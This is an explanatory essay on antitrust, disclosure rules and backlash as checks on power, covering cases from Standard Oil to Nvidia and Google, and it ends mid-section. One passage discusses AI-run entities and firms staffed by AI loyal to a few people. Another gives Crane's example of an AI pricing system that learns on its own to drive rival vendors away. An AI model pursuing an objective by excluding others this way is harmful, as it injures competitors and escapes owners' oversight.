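# Antitrust, disclosure rules and political backlash as checks on power gained by ordinary means

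## What counts as a check on power, and what it has to do

Checks on power are the rules, institutions and collective reactions that can limit what a powerful actor does, or take some of its power away. Many of the best-known checks restrain governments, but others restrain companies, rich individuals and political groups, which usually become powerful by growing, buying rivals, lobbying officials and paying for campaigns. Conventional power accumulation means gaining wealth, market position or political influence by ordinary and mostly legal means, without force or a coup. Societies limit it through competition law, disclosure and campaign-finance rules, sanctions, and public backlash.

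The classic case is Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated in Ohio in 1870. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1911 opinion in *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. United States*, the government alleged that the partners had acquired all but three or four of Cleveland's thirty-five or forty refineries by 1872 and controlled 90 percent of the American oil business by 1882. It also alleged that they were helped by railroad rebates that their competitors did not get.

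Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a current example among the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Its revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts its valuation close to $1 trillion. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules (Koltai, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, 2026).

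Power gained by ordinary means is awkward to check because most of the individual moves are unobjectionable. Even the government's lawyers in the Standard Oil case conceded that buying one competitor, taken alone, was lawful. They objected to the overall scheme that the purchases were part of. So anyone who wants to restrain such an actor has to say where ordinary business or politics stops being acceptable, and then act on that judgment.

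### Five steps

Before a check constrains anyone, people have to notice the actor, attribute the conduct to someone, decide it is unacceptable, act on that decision, and secure compliance. Real cases rarely follow such a neat order, but the list is useful because checks fail at different steps, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another.

Noticing a gain in power is often difficult. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies in the United States must report most large mergers to the competition authorities before completing them. In 2021, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presented a study of what Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had bought between 2010 and 2019 without filing a report. The study covered 616 transactions worth $1 million or more, according to Axios' *FTC releases findings on how Big Tech eats little tech* (2021). Of these, 94 exceeded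 the size threshold for reporting, though other exemptions may have covered them. In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Regarding Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions* (2021), Slaughter said that the FTC does not always know about all the transactions that it should. Most of the 616 deals may have been harmless, but without filings, officials had no routine occasion to ask about them.

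Attribution fails when people can see the conduct but not who is behind it. Super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, must name their donors. Late in the 2026 midterm campaign, a cluster of Democratic super PACs named a non-profit as the source of at least $26 million. The non-profit had formed only weeks before and does not have to name its own donors. The New York Times reported this in a story excerpted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026), and a watchdog group has since filed a federal complaint. The technique is old. The government alleged that Rockefeller's group left some of the refineries it acquired in the names of their original owners, who had become stockholders in Standard Oil.

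Deciding can go wrong even when most of the facts are known. Standard Oil's lawyers admitted many of the acquisitions but disputed their meaning. The government described a forty-year scheme to crush competitors, while the company described lawful competition by gifted businessmen who had made oil products cheaper. The record ran to twenty-three volumes and about twelve thousand pages, and a court-appointed examiner spent twenty-one months gathering the evidence and reporting on it. Chief Justice White called the result a "jungle of conflicting testimony". The courts eventually reached a decision, but a long enough delay can help a firm that is still growing as much as an acquittal would.

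A check can also fail at the point of action, even when every earlier step has worked. The Federal Election Commission enforces US campaign-finance law, and by December 2026 vacancies had kept it from meeting on possible violations for 19 months, its longest stretch without a quorum in half a century. CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) that the commission was down to two members. The New York Times account in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) lists the president and the richest man in the world among the hundreds of people whose cases are waiting. Dozens of the cases will probably be dismissed, even though somebody noticed the conduct and the complaints name the people involved.

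A check on power also has to secure compliance. In 1882 Standard Oil's owners placed the stock of forty corporations in the hands of nine trustees. Ohio's highest court declared that trust agreement void in March 1892, and the trustees appeared to begin dissolving the trust. But according to the government, they moved their stock in 64 of the 84 companies they controlled to the other 20, which they continued to control. Ohio's attorney general started contempt proceedings in 1897. In 1899 the group moved its holdings into a New Jersey company, and federal lawyers attacked that arrangement in 1906, fourteen years after Ohio had won its case.

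### Four families of check

Checks on power gained by ordinary means fall into four groups, which differ most in their triggers and lags. A trigger is the observable fact that sets a check in motion, such as a market share, a merger filing or a scandal. The lag is the time from the trigger until the check constrains the actor.

| Family | Trigger | Who decides | Typical lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
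| Competition law | A merger filing, a dominant market share, a complaint from rivals or customers | Competition agencies and courts | Weeks to months for a merger review; years for a lawsuit |
| Disclosure and political-money rules | A donation, a lobbying contract, spending above a limit | Regulators and courts; voters, who can use what the reports reveal | Days to months for a report to appear; often years for a penalty |
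| Sanctions (orders that freeze assets or forbid dealings) | A government's finding that an actor threatens security or foreign policy | The head of government or ministers, through agencies | Days once the government has decided; the decision itself may take months |
| Backlash | A scandal, a visible harm, an unpopular project | Nobody in particular: voters, customers, employees, legislators | Weeks to months for a change of tactics; an election cycle or more for a new law |

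The lags in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they depend heavily on which event is treated as the trigger. A short lag counted from a late trigger is therefore weak evidence that a check works quickly. The Standard Oil case took four and a half years counted from the filing of the federal suit, nineteen from the Ohio ruling, and twenty-nine from the year by which the company allegedly held 90 percent of its industry. For the first eight of those twenty-nine years, however, Congress had not yet passed the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust statute under which the government sued.

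Backlash differs from antitrust and disclosure rules in that no office runs it and no statute sets when it starts. A recent example is the backlash against the AI industry during the 2026 midterms. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the spending of two rival networks of super PACs, one financed by OpenAI's president and investors, the other by donors including Anthropic's chief executive. Together they put $50.7 million into the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against a single congressional candidate in New York. Then public anger grew over data centres and jobs. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how far opinion had turned against AI. That seems plausible, though spending records can establish only that the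 networks pulled back, not why.

Political backlash, like regulation, depends on knowing who is responsible. Koltai found that money from one super PAC, Leading the Future, paid for an advertisement in Utah praising a Democrat for fighting the MAGA movement and another in Texas praising a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentioned AI, so a voter who dislikes the AI industry would have no reason to connect the advertisements with it and could hardly punish it for them.

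### Before the fact and after it

Some checks act before an actor gains power. The main examples are merger review in competition law and caps on donations or spending in politics. Lawsuits and elections come afterwards, when a firm already dominates its market or an official has taken office.

The case for acting early came up in the Standard Oil argument. The company's lawyers read the Sherman Act as forbidding only the unlawful means of getting a monopoly, so a court could stop the means but had to leave the monopoly standing. The government's lawyers answered that, on that reading, a firm that escaped attack until it controlled its whole industry would be beyond the reach of the law. Its size alone would keep competitors out, so it could drop the unlawful methods. The government's lawyers were defending a court's power to break up an existing monopoly, but their worry applies to any check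 that acts after the fact, because it has to restrain the actor at its strongest.

When officials act early, they have to predict harm that hasn't happened, and they will sometimes block things that would have turned out fine. They also need a clear threshold for deciding what to review, and anything below it goes through without review, as many of the technology companies' 616 acquisitions did. Some areas have no early check. US law doesn't cap donations to super PACs, for example, so disclosure has to serve as the check.

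Disclosure can act as a check in an election only if voters learn who is paying before they vote. Campaign Legal Center's *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* describes committees that form shortly before an election and time their activity so that voters lack accurate information about it. A donor's name released a week after the vote can still support a complaint, but it comes too late to inform voters in that election.

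Another gap matters particularly for AI developers. Early checks mostly respond to events such as a merger, a donation or a contract, and a company that grows by selling more of its own product produces none of these. Such growth is also not monopolization, the US offence of gaining or keeping monopoly power by excluding rivals rather than competing on merit. It therefore mostly faces the slower, after-the-fact checks, if it faces any.

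### Three cases and two questions

AI could enter this picture in three ways, and arguments about one of them often get carried over to another where they don't fit.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that large undertakings have always needed large workforces (130,000 people for the Manhattan Project at its peak, about 1.5 million for Amazon today) and that a leader has to persuade those people that the project is at least acceptable. A person or small group using AI to do the work could gain power without persuading a workforce, but courts could still summon them and voters could still reject them.

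An AI developer may itself grow powerful. No company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output, but 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a developer's AI systems speed up the building of their successors, giving the developer a temporary monopoly and letting it outgrow the rest of the economy. 80,000 Hours calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on several things going the developer's way. A milder version, in which a few developers become very rich and politically active, doesn't depend on those things and is already under way. In both versions, the developer is a registered company with managers and shareholders.

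The last case is an AI-run entity, which is a company or other organisation in which AI agents make most of the decisions, regardless of who legally owns it. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. The legal owner may have little idea what the organisation is doing or why.

One case can turn into another. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that companies might replace most of their employees with AI systems loyal to a few people at the top. Such a company would be much closer to being run by AI, even though its registration, brand and board stayed the same. If the people at the top were using it to capture a government, all three descriptions would apply at once.

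A check acts in time only if the conduct triggers it and it takes effect before the actor becomes strong enough to block or ignore it. For Standard Oil, all three took years or decades. Hadshar is concerned that existing checks evolved to work at human speeds, and AI might greatly shorten the time an actor needs to become that strong. AI might also speed up the first two if regulators, journalists and courts use it well, but it is unclear whether the checks would still act in time.

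The other question is whether an actor is legible to a check, meaning that people can describe it in the categories the check uses: a named person or firm, an owner, a market, an agreement, a payment. Anthropic is highly legible. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document the company must file before selling shares to the public, gives its state of incorporation, its employer identification number, a San Francisco address and the names of two officers who can receive legal papers on its behalf. An AI-run entity might be able to fill in all those lines too, but it is unclear whether the names would lead a court or regulator to whoever, or whatever, was making the decisions.

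## What competition law forbids and what it permits

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids some agreements between companies, some ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, and mergers that would probably weaken competition. Companies may otherwise grow as much as they can, and the law has no rule against their being large, rich or well connected.

### The Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing between rivals as illegal whatever its effects, but for most other agreements they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The law applies only to agreements between separate parties. The law professor Daniel Crane notes in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (2024) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as a single entity, so agreements between them cannot violate section 1. This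 means that two rivals commit a crime if they agree on a price, but one of them can set the same price alone after winning all the other's customers by honest selling.

Nobody has settled how section 1 applies to AI. Lawyers disagree about whether it counts as an agreement when pricing algorithms arrive at the same high price. In September 2026 a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

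Section 2 applies to firms acting alone. It makes monopolizing a market an offence but does not define "monopolize". Courts take their definition from *United States v. Grinnell Corp.*, a 1966 Supreme Court case about a company with 87 percent of the American market for centrally monitored fire and burglar alarms. The plaintiff must prove that the firm has monopoly power in some market and that it gained or kept this power wilfully, rather than simply growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

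Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and courts usually infer it from market share. In the Alcoa case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent of a market was enough, 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and 33 percent was certainly not enough. Later courts haven't followed his figures exactly, but a firm with less than half of its market rarely loses a monopolization case.

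A company's market share depends on how the market is defined, and that definition often decides the case. In the early 1950s du Pont sold almost 75 percent of the cellophane in the United States. But the Supreme Court ruled for the company in 1956 because customers could switch to foil, waxed paper and other wrappings, and du Pont had less than 20 percent of the market for all flexible packaging.

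Under the other half of the Grinnell test, a firm that develops a much better product and wins 95 percent of its market has a monopoly but has done nothing illegal. It may even charge monopoly prices. But it can break the law if, for example, it pays distributors to turn rivals away or refuses to sell customers an essential product unless they also buy a second one. The exemption makes sense because without it, a firm close to winning its market would have an incentive to stop improving. It also means that in cases about honest growth, courts never consider whether the resulting power is dangerous.

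### Mergers and the concentration index

The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government intervene earlier. Section 7 forbids an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so officials can act on a prediction, even if neither company has a monopoly. Officials at the FTC or the Justice Department examine the deal, and if they object and the companies won't drop or change it, they have to persuade a court to stop it.

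Officials measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. A market with a single firm scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal firms scores 100. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

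If the two smallest firms merge, their contributions of 400 and 100 become 30² = 900, so the index rises by 400 to 3,400. The rise is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10. Under the merger guidelines that the two agencies issued in 2023, officials presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. This merger easily meets the 1,800 test but just misses the 30 percent test, because the merged firm would have exactly 30 percent. The companies can still try to rebut the presumption, and the guidelines don't bind judges.

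Suppose instead that nobody merges, and the largest firm grows from 40 to 60 percent by taking customers from the other three in proportion to their size. The shares become 60, 20, about 13.3 and about 6.7, and the index rises to roughly 4,220. This increase is three times what the merger would have caused, but it triggers no review. The index matters legally when somebody proposes a deal. At other times it only describes the market, although a high figure may prompt officials to look for misconduct.

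### Europe's rules on dominance and gatekeepers

EU law forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. Dominance itself is lawful, as monopoly is in the United States, but the threshold is lower. European courts presume dominance at a market share of 50 percent. In principle, the ban also covers unfairly high prices, which US law does not prohibit. But EU law has no equivalent of the US offence of attempting to monopolize, so the ban doesn't cover a firm's misconduct before it becomes dominant.

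In a typical case, the European Commission decided in 2009 that Intel had abused its dominance by trying to exclude its rival AMD from a market for computer processors, and fined it €1.06 billion. Among other things, Intel had paid computer makers to cancel or postpone machines with AMD chips, according to *Intel saga may finally be at an end* by the law firm Macfarlanes. The courts threw out the rest of the case, which concerned rebates, and in 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the payments. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in December 2025 but cut the fine by about €140 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025). Macfarlanes says the whole affair lasted more than 25 years. Larger fines have survived, including one of €4.1 billion against Google over Android, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds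 €4.1B Google Android Fine*.

The Digital Markets Act is the EU's attempt to avoid such cases by imposing duties in advance. It applies to gatekeepers, companies that run a large online service that businesses use to reach consumers. A company is presumed to qualify if it has at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users there. A gatekeeper must, for example, let people install apps from outside its own app store, and it may not rank its own products above those of rivals. The Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove that the conduct caused harm, but it must still defend its decisions in court, where Meta won a partial victory in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

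These thresholds are closer to a rule triggered by size than anything in the Sherman Act. But the duties apply only to listed services, such as search engines, app stores, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The list doesn't include chips or AI models as such, although a chatbot might count as a search engine or a virtual assistant. Gatekeepers also have to tell the Commission before they buy another digital company, even a very small one, but the Digital Markets Act doesn't empower the Commission to block the purchase.

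### Small shares of many markets

All these tests except the gatekeeper rules start from a particular market. A firm with 8 percent of each of fifty markets would be far below the 33 percent that Hand thought was certainly not a monopoly, and far below any European definition of dominance. It would add only 64 points to the concentration index in each market. Yet if each market were worth $100 billion a year, the firm would take in $400 billion a year.

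The firm could even buy competitors. Suppose it acquires a rival with 6 percent of each of the fifty markets. The index would rise by 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 points in each, just under the 100 that the guidelines require for a presumption of harm. The combined firm would have 14 percent of each market and revenue of $700 billion. It would have had to report a deal of this size, and officials could investigate the deal on other grounds, but neither numerical presumption would apply.

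This may be the right result for competition law. If each of the fifty markets has plenty of other sellers, customers can go elsewhere and the firm can't charge them too much. But the firm's political influence depends on its total revenue, which pays for lobbying and lets it survive a long lawsuit or threaten to move jobs out of a region. A legislator who depends on such a firm will probably not care that it has no more than 8 percent of any market.

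US law lets officials and courts look beyond a single market, but only to a limited extent. The 2023 guidelines allow officials to consider a series of acquisitions together, and a merger can be illegal because one company would otherwise have entered the other's market as a competitor. In 1967 the Supreme Court stopped Procter & Gamble from keeping Clorox, even though Procter & Gamble made no bleach. But the case still depended on strength in one market, because Clorox had nearly half of the national market for household bleach and Procter & Gamble's size might have protected that position.

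AI could make broad firms of this kind more common. Crane argues that designing a shoe and designing a car look very different to a human team, but may be similar prediction and optimisation problems for an AI system. In his example, a system that writes insurance products learns to prevent fires, then to build houses, then cars, then aircraft. He expects such a firm to dominate the markets it enters. But it might equally end up with a modest share of a great many markets, which would make it harder to act against under current law than the monopolist he has in mind.

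### Important companies with little revenue

The EU normally reviews only deals in which at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models and data. Hugging Face has annual revenue of $150 million, which is below the EU threshold.

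Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue. A turnover test measures what customers already pay, but Hugging Face matters because so many developers get their models from it, often for free. The EU also has an alternative test with a lower threshold of €100 million, but Hugging Face would need to earn about three-quarters of its worldwide revenue in the EU to meet it.

US filing rules depend mainly on a deal's value, so regulators were unlikely to miss Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI and use it against rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The department is also several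 years into a broader investigation of how Nvidia sells its chips. A separate French investigation was almost complete in July 2026, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

European officials have faced the threshold problem with Nvidia before. In 2024 Nvidia was buying Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software helps companies share out work among AI chips, for about $700 million, though the startup's revenue was negligible. The Commission had usually reviewed such deals at the request of countries that had no power to review them themselves, but in September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that the Commission could not accept such requests.

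Italian law provided a way round the ruling. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Italy's competition authority can call in a deal below the normal thresholds if the deal poses a concrete risk to competition and either meets one of Italy's two turnover tests or involves companies with at least €5 billion of combined worldwide turnover. The authority called in the Run:ai deal and referred it to the European Commission, which accepted the referral in October 2024. According to Weil, another law firm, the Commission was also encouraging other countries with such powers to refer deals.

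The Commission then cleared the purchase without conditions. EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA* records its finding that Nvidia was probably dominant worldwide in graphics processors for data centres. But the Commission concluded that Nvidia had neither the ability nor the incentive to make its chips work badly with rival software, because widely used tools ensure compatibility, as Run:ai's competitors confirmed. Civil-society groups had asked for an in-depth investigation. In ARTICLE 19's *European Commission*, one of them calls the deal a means for Nvidia to reinforce its dominance in chips. That concern was broader than the question the Commission had examined, which was about compatibility between two products.

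Nvidia sued anyway, to contest the Commission's right to review the deal. It argues that Italy's call-in powers are loosely defined and discretionary, that the Commission breached the Illumina ruling by accepting the referral, and that Italy made its request too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*, 2026). The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

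The ruling matters for Hugging Face because a referral is one of the few ways Brussels could review that purchase. Nine EU countries have call-in powers and another twelve are due to get them. If the Commission loses, several national authorities might have to review the same deal at different times, an Irish competition official warned in Boyce's *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (2026). He also said that nearly all of the nine, apart from Italy, had called in only one merger each. So even if the Commission wins, call-in powers are a check that officials seldom use. Germany and Austria have a more predictable solution, a threshold based on the deal's price, but it applies only if the target does significant business there.

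Some deals avoid the thresholds because they are not mergers in the ordinary sense. In a $20 billion deal, Nvidia licensed the chip startup Groq's technology and hired its top executives, but did not buy the company. Stan reports that the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to escape merger review. Lowering the thresholds would not help, because the question is whether such a deal counts as an acquisition at all.

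### Whether AI tends towards monopoly

How much these rules matter for AI developers depends partly on whether their industry stays competitive. Several scholars think it may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, illustrate this with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls in the world. If someone built a second factory, competition would force both owners to sell at the cost of making one more ball, and neither would recover the cost of building their factory. Nobody therefore has much reason to build the second one.

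AI models look somewhat similar, because training a leading model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman add that a developer with more users collects more data, which improves its model and attracts still more users. They want governments to act before the leaders become entrenched, with measures such as price regulation and publicly funded alternatives. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra also warn that high fixed costs could concentrate the market for the most capable models. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, whom Bologa quotes, describe a "double harm" in which AI lowers the wages of the workers it displaces while market power keeps the price of AI high.

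Goldstein and Salib accept that only three or four companies work at the frontier, but they deny that AI is a natural monopoly, mainly because they think competitors can follow quickly. Capability rises slowly with computing power, so the last gains in performance are very expensive, and better algorithms keep reducing the cost of reaching any given level. A model as good as today's best therefore becomes cheap to train about six months later. They point to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose v3 model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also argue that user data matters less than it used to, because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. The scarce input is then good practice environments, which engineers can build without a huge user base.

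This disagreement is partly about market definition, as the cellophane case was. If customers regard a six-month-old model as an adequate substitute, the market includes many cheap followers and nobody is close to a monopoly. That is probably right for drafting letters, but it is less convincing for finding security flaws before an opponent does, or for AI research itself, where being six months ahead may be most of the value. If a developer can use its best model to build the next one faster, followers might also fall further behind. Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue indefinitely, but that depends on the leaders not pulling away in this way.

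The two sides also sometimes discuss different products. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, whereas Narechania and Sitaraman are also concerned about them. The market for AI models can be competitive even when the market for the chips that run them is not, which is roughly what the Commission's finding about Nvidia suggests.

Goldstein and Salib advise policymakers to do nothing for now. They argue that some market power rewards companies for innovating, so regulating it away could mean higher prices and worse models later. This reasoning is a little hard to reconcile with their argument about followers. If rivals can copy a model's performance within months, it is not obvious how the leader earns back the cost of training it. Perhaps a few months of high revenue are enough. If they aren't, leading developers will have a strong incentive to find other ways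 to keep customers, and a section 2 case would start with those efforts.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about monopoly doesn't lead them to conclude that AI companies will be weak. In one future they sketch, the companies have enormous revenues and are "immensely powerful", despite having no monopoly power and very thin profit margins. Competition law would have nothing to correct in that future.

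### Crane's case that antitrust will fail

Crane is much more pessimistic about competition than Goldstein and Salib. He argues that AI, together with robotics and other general-purpose technologies, will undermine the assumptions behind antitrust over years or decades. Some of these assumptions concern the reasons for wanting competition, such as the idea that market prices reveal what people want better than any planner could. The more immediate assumptions, which concern enforcement, are that very large firms can be avoided at a tolerable cost and that courts can recognise anticompetitive conduct.

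Crane expects the advantages of scale to continue for AI firms far beyond the point where they ran out in earlier industries. Courts could break up Standard Oil without much harm to consumers, he says, because smaller oil companies were about as efficient. Breaking up a dominant AI firm might mean giving up lifesaving medicines and much cheaper goods, and he doubts that voters would accept this. If the firm had simply outperformed everyone, there would also be no misconduct to punish.

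His example for conduct is an automated ice cream stand on a beach. Its owner tells the AI system to maximise profits without ever selling below marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more ice cream. The system learns to cut its price almost to that level whenever another vendor appears, and the other vendors stop coming. Predatory pricing normally requires a price below some measure of cost, so the owner has broken no rule. Nobody told the system to exclude anyone, and how it arrived at the strategy can't easily be reconstructed.

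The example is good, but it is less specific to AI than it seems. A human vendor who followed the same strategy would also be safe under US law, because the price never falls below cost. AI may make the strategy easier to discover and to apply consistently, which is a reason to change the rule on pricing, but this doesn't imply that courts will fail to recognize exclusion in general. A court can still read a contract that forbids distributors to deal with rivals, whether a manager or a machine proposed it, and courts judge such contracts largely by their effects.

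Crane's prediction about scale has not held up especially well so far. He cites Microsoft's Bing, which struggled for years to catch Google's search engine, as evidence that an early lead in AI tends to last. The fast followers Goldstein and Salib describe are evidence against that, at least for AI models. Crane also allows that returns to scale may flatten and that today's technology giants may not be the ones that survive. Still, a few years of close competition can't rule out the outcome he describes, particularly if AI begins to speed up its own development. If that outcome came about, his argument about the Grinnell test would hold, because the leading firm would have monopoly power but a plaintiff would have no exclusionary conduct to prove.

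Crane expects merger control to last longest, because companies that want to combine still need permission, however capable their technology is. Officials' attention to Nvidia's purchases fits this. But the Groq deal suggests that merger control may be a weaker check than Crane assumes, since a company can acquire much of what it wants from another through licences and job offers. Crane also points out that a firm that can grow indefinitely by itself doesn't need to merge.

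Crane proposes replacing antitrust with regulation of AI systems' objectives, for example by requiring a dominant firm's system to maximise social welfare and share the gains. He thinks this is feasible because an AI system's objective, unlike a person's motives, is explicit in its programming. That is a fair description of a pricing program with a single formula to maximise, but it fits modern AI models badly because their aims come from training on examples and rewards and are not written in the code. A regulator would have to work out a model's actual aims, which could be harder than establishing a human monopolist's intentions.

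## What a century of antitrust cases achieved

Seven cases supply most of the evidence about what US monopolization law can do to a very large company. The cases against Standard Oil and AT&T ended in break-ups. The Microsoft case and two Google cases led to orders about the companies' conduct. The government dropped its case against IBM and lost its case against Meta, but has appealed the Meta ruling.

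| Case | Dominant by about | Suit | Ruling on liability | Outcome | Years from suit to outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Oil | 1882 (alleged) | Nov 1906 | Nov 1909 | Break-up upheld, May 1911 | 4.5 |
| IBM | 1960 | Jan 1969 | None | Case dropped, Jan 1982 | 13.0, no remedy |
| AT&T | 1930s | Nov 1974 | None (settled) | Break-up approved, Aug 1982 | 7.8 |
| Microsoft | 1990 | May 1998 | Apr 2000 | Conduct order, Nov 2002 | 4.5 |
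| Google search | 2009 | Oct 2020 | Aug 2024 | Conduct order, Dec 2025 | 5.1 |
| Google ad tech | 2011 | Jan 2023 | Apr 2025 | Conduct order, Sept 2026 | 3.6 |
| Meta | 2011 (alleged) | Dec 2020 | Nov 2025 | Government lost, Nov 2025 | 4.9, no remedy |

The five remedies took an average of 5.1 years from the filing of the suit to the court's order. The real delay was longer, because AT&T didn't split up until January 1984 and appeals could still change both Google orders. The average also leaves out the years before anyone sued. Google already received 80 percent of US search queries in 2009, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The order in the search case came sixteen years later.

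### Standard Oil, IBM and AT&T

Standard Oil's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90 percent to about two-thirds when the Supreme Court upheld its break-up. New oil fields in Texas had created rivals such as Gulf and Texaco. The decree split Standard Oil into thirty-four companies, but stockholders received shares in each of them in proportion to what they already owned, so the same people controlled them all. For years the new companies mostly kept to their old sales territories and didn't compete with each other. Their share prices rose, and Rockefeller became richer than he had been before the ruling.

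Still, independence let some of the companies do things that head office had blocked. William Burton, who ran refining at Standard's Indiana company, had found a way to get about twice as much gasoline from a barrel of crude oil. According to Daniel Yergin's *The Prize* (1991), head office refused to pay for the equipment, and the Indiana company built it soon after the break-up.

The IBM case produced no order. When the Justice Department sued in January 1969, IBM had roughly 70 percent of the market for general-purpose computers. The trial alone lasted about six years. In January 1982 William Baxter, the new head of the department's antitrust division, dropped the case as without merit. By then smaller computers had become a substantial business, and the market the government had described in 1969 mattered less.

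Baxter settled the AT&T case on the same day. AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone networks, the dominant long-distance service and a large equipment maker. Competitors in long distance and equipment needed the local networks to reach customers, and the government had accused AT&T of using its control of those networks to keep them out. Under the settlement AT&T gave up the local networks, which became seven regional companies, and kept the rest. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s, and prices fell a great deal.

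Some of the fall in prices came from regulators changing the fees that long-distance companies paid for local connections. But AT&T is the clearest case of a break-up followed by real competition in the market it was meant to open. The break-up also had unusual advantages. AT&T had agreed to it, and its local telephone companies were already separate subsidiaries, so the lawyers did not have to split a single business. The new structure didn't last, however. Congress loosened the rules in 1996, the regional companies began buying each other, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name.

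### Microsoft and the standard for break-ups

Throughout the 1990s Microsoft's Windows had more than 90 percent of the market for operating systems on standard personal computers. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because programmers might write software for the browser, which ran on any operating system. Microsoft used its contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape out. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found this illegal and in June 2000 ordered Microsoft to split in two.

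A year later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the central finding of monopolization but threw out the break-up. Jackson had held no hearing on remedies and had talked privately to reporters about the case. The court also said that judges should have stronger evidence that illegal conduct caused a monopoly before breaking up a company, and it noted that most earlier break-ups involved companies formed by mergers.

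The Justice Department then stopped seeking a break-up of Microsoft and settled. The 2002 order barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed rival software, and required it to disclose the technical information that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows. Microsoft took so long to write usable documentation that the court extended parts of the order until 2011.

None of this helped Netscape. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had over 90 percent of browser use when the order came, and it lost its lead only years later, to Firefox and then Google's Chrome. Windows remained dominant on personal computers, but much of computing moved to phones and the web, where Microsoft was weak. The order may have made it easier for new companies to grow there, but it didn't restore the competition that Microsoft had destroyed.

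### Google search

Nobody disputes that Google first won the search market with a better product. Vaheesan (2026) agrees in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, although he works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. The case was about how Google kept its dominance, which falls under the second half of the Grinnell test.

Google paid browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine on their products. The contracts shut out rivals because users rarely change a default. Judge Amit Mehta found that the contracts covered half of all US searches, and that this mattered because search engines improve by learning from what people type and click. A rival with fewer searches learned less, so its results stayed worse. It then earned less from advertising and could not outbid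 Google when the contracts came up for renewal.

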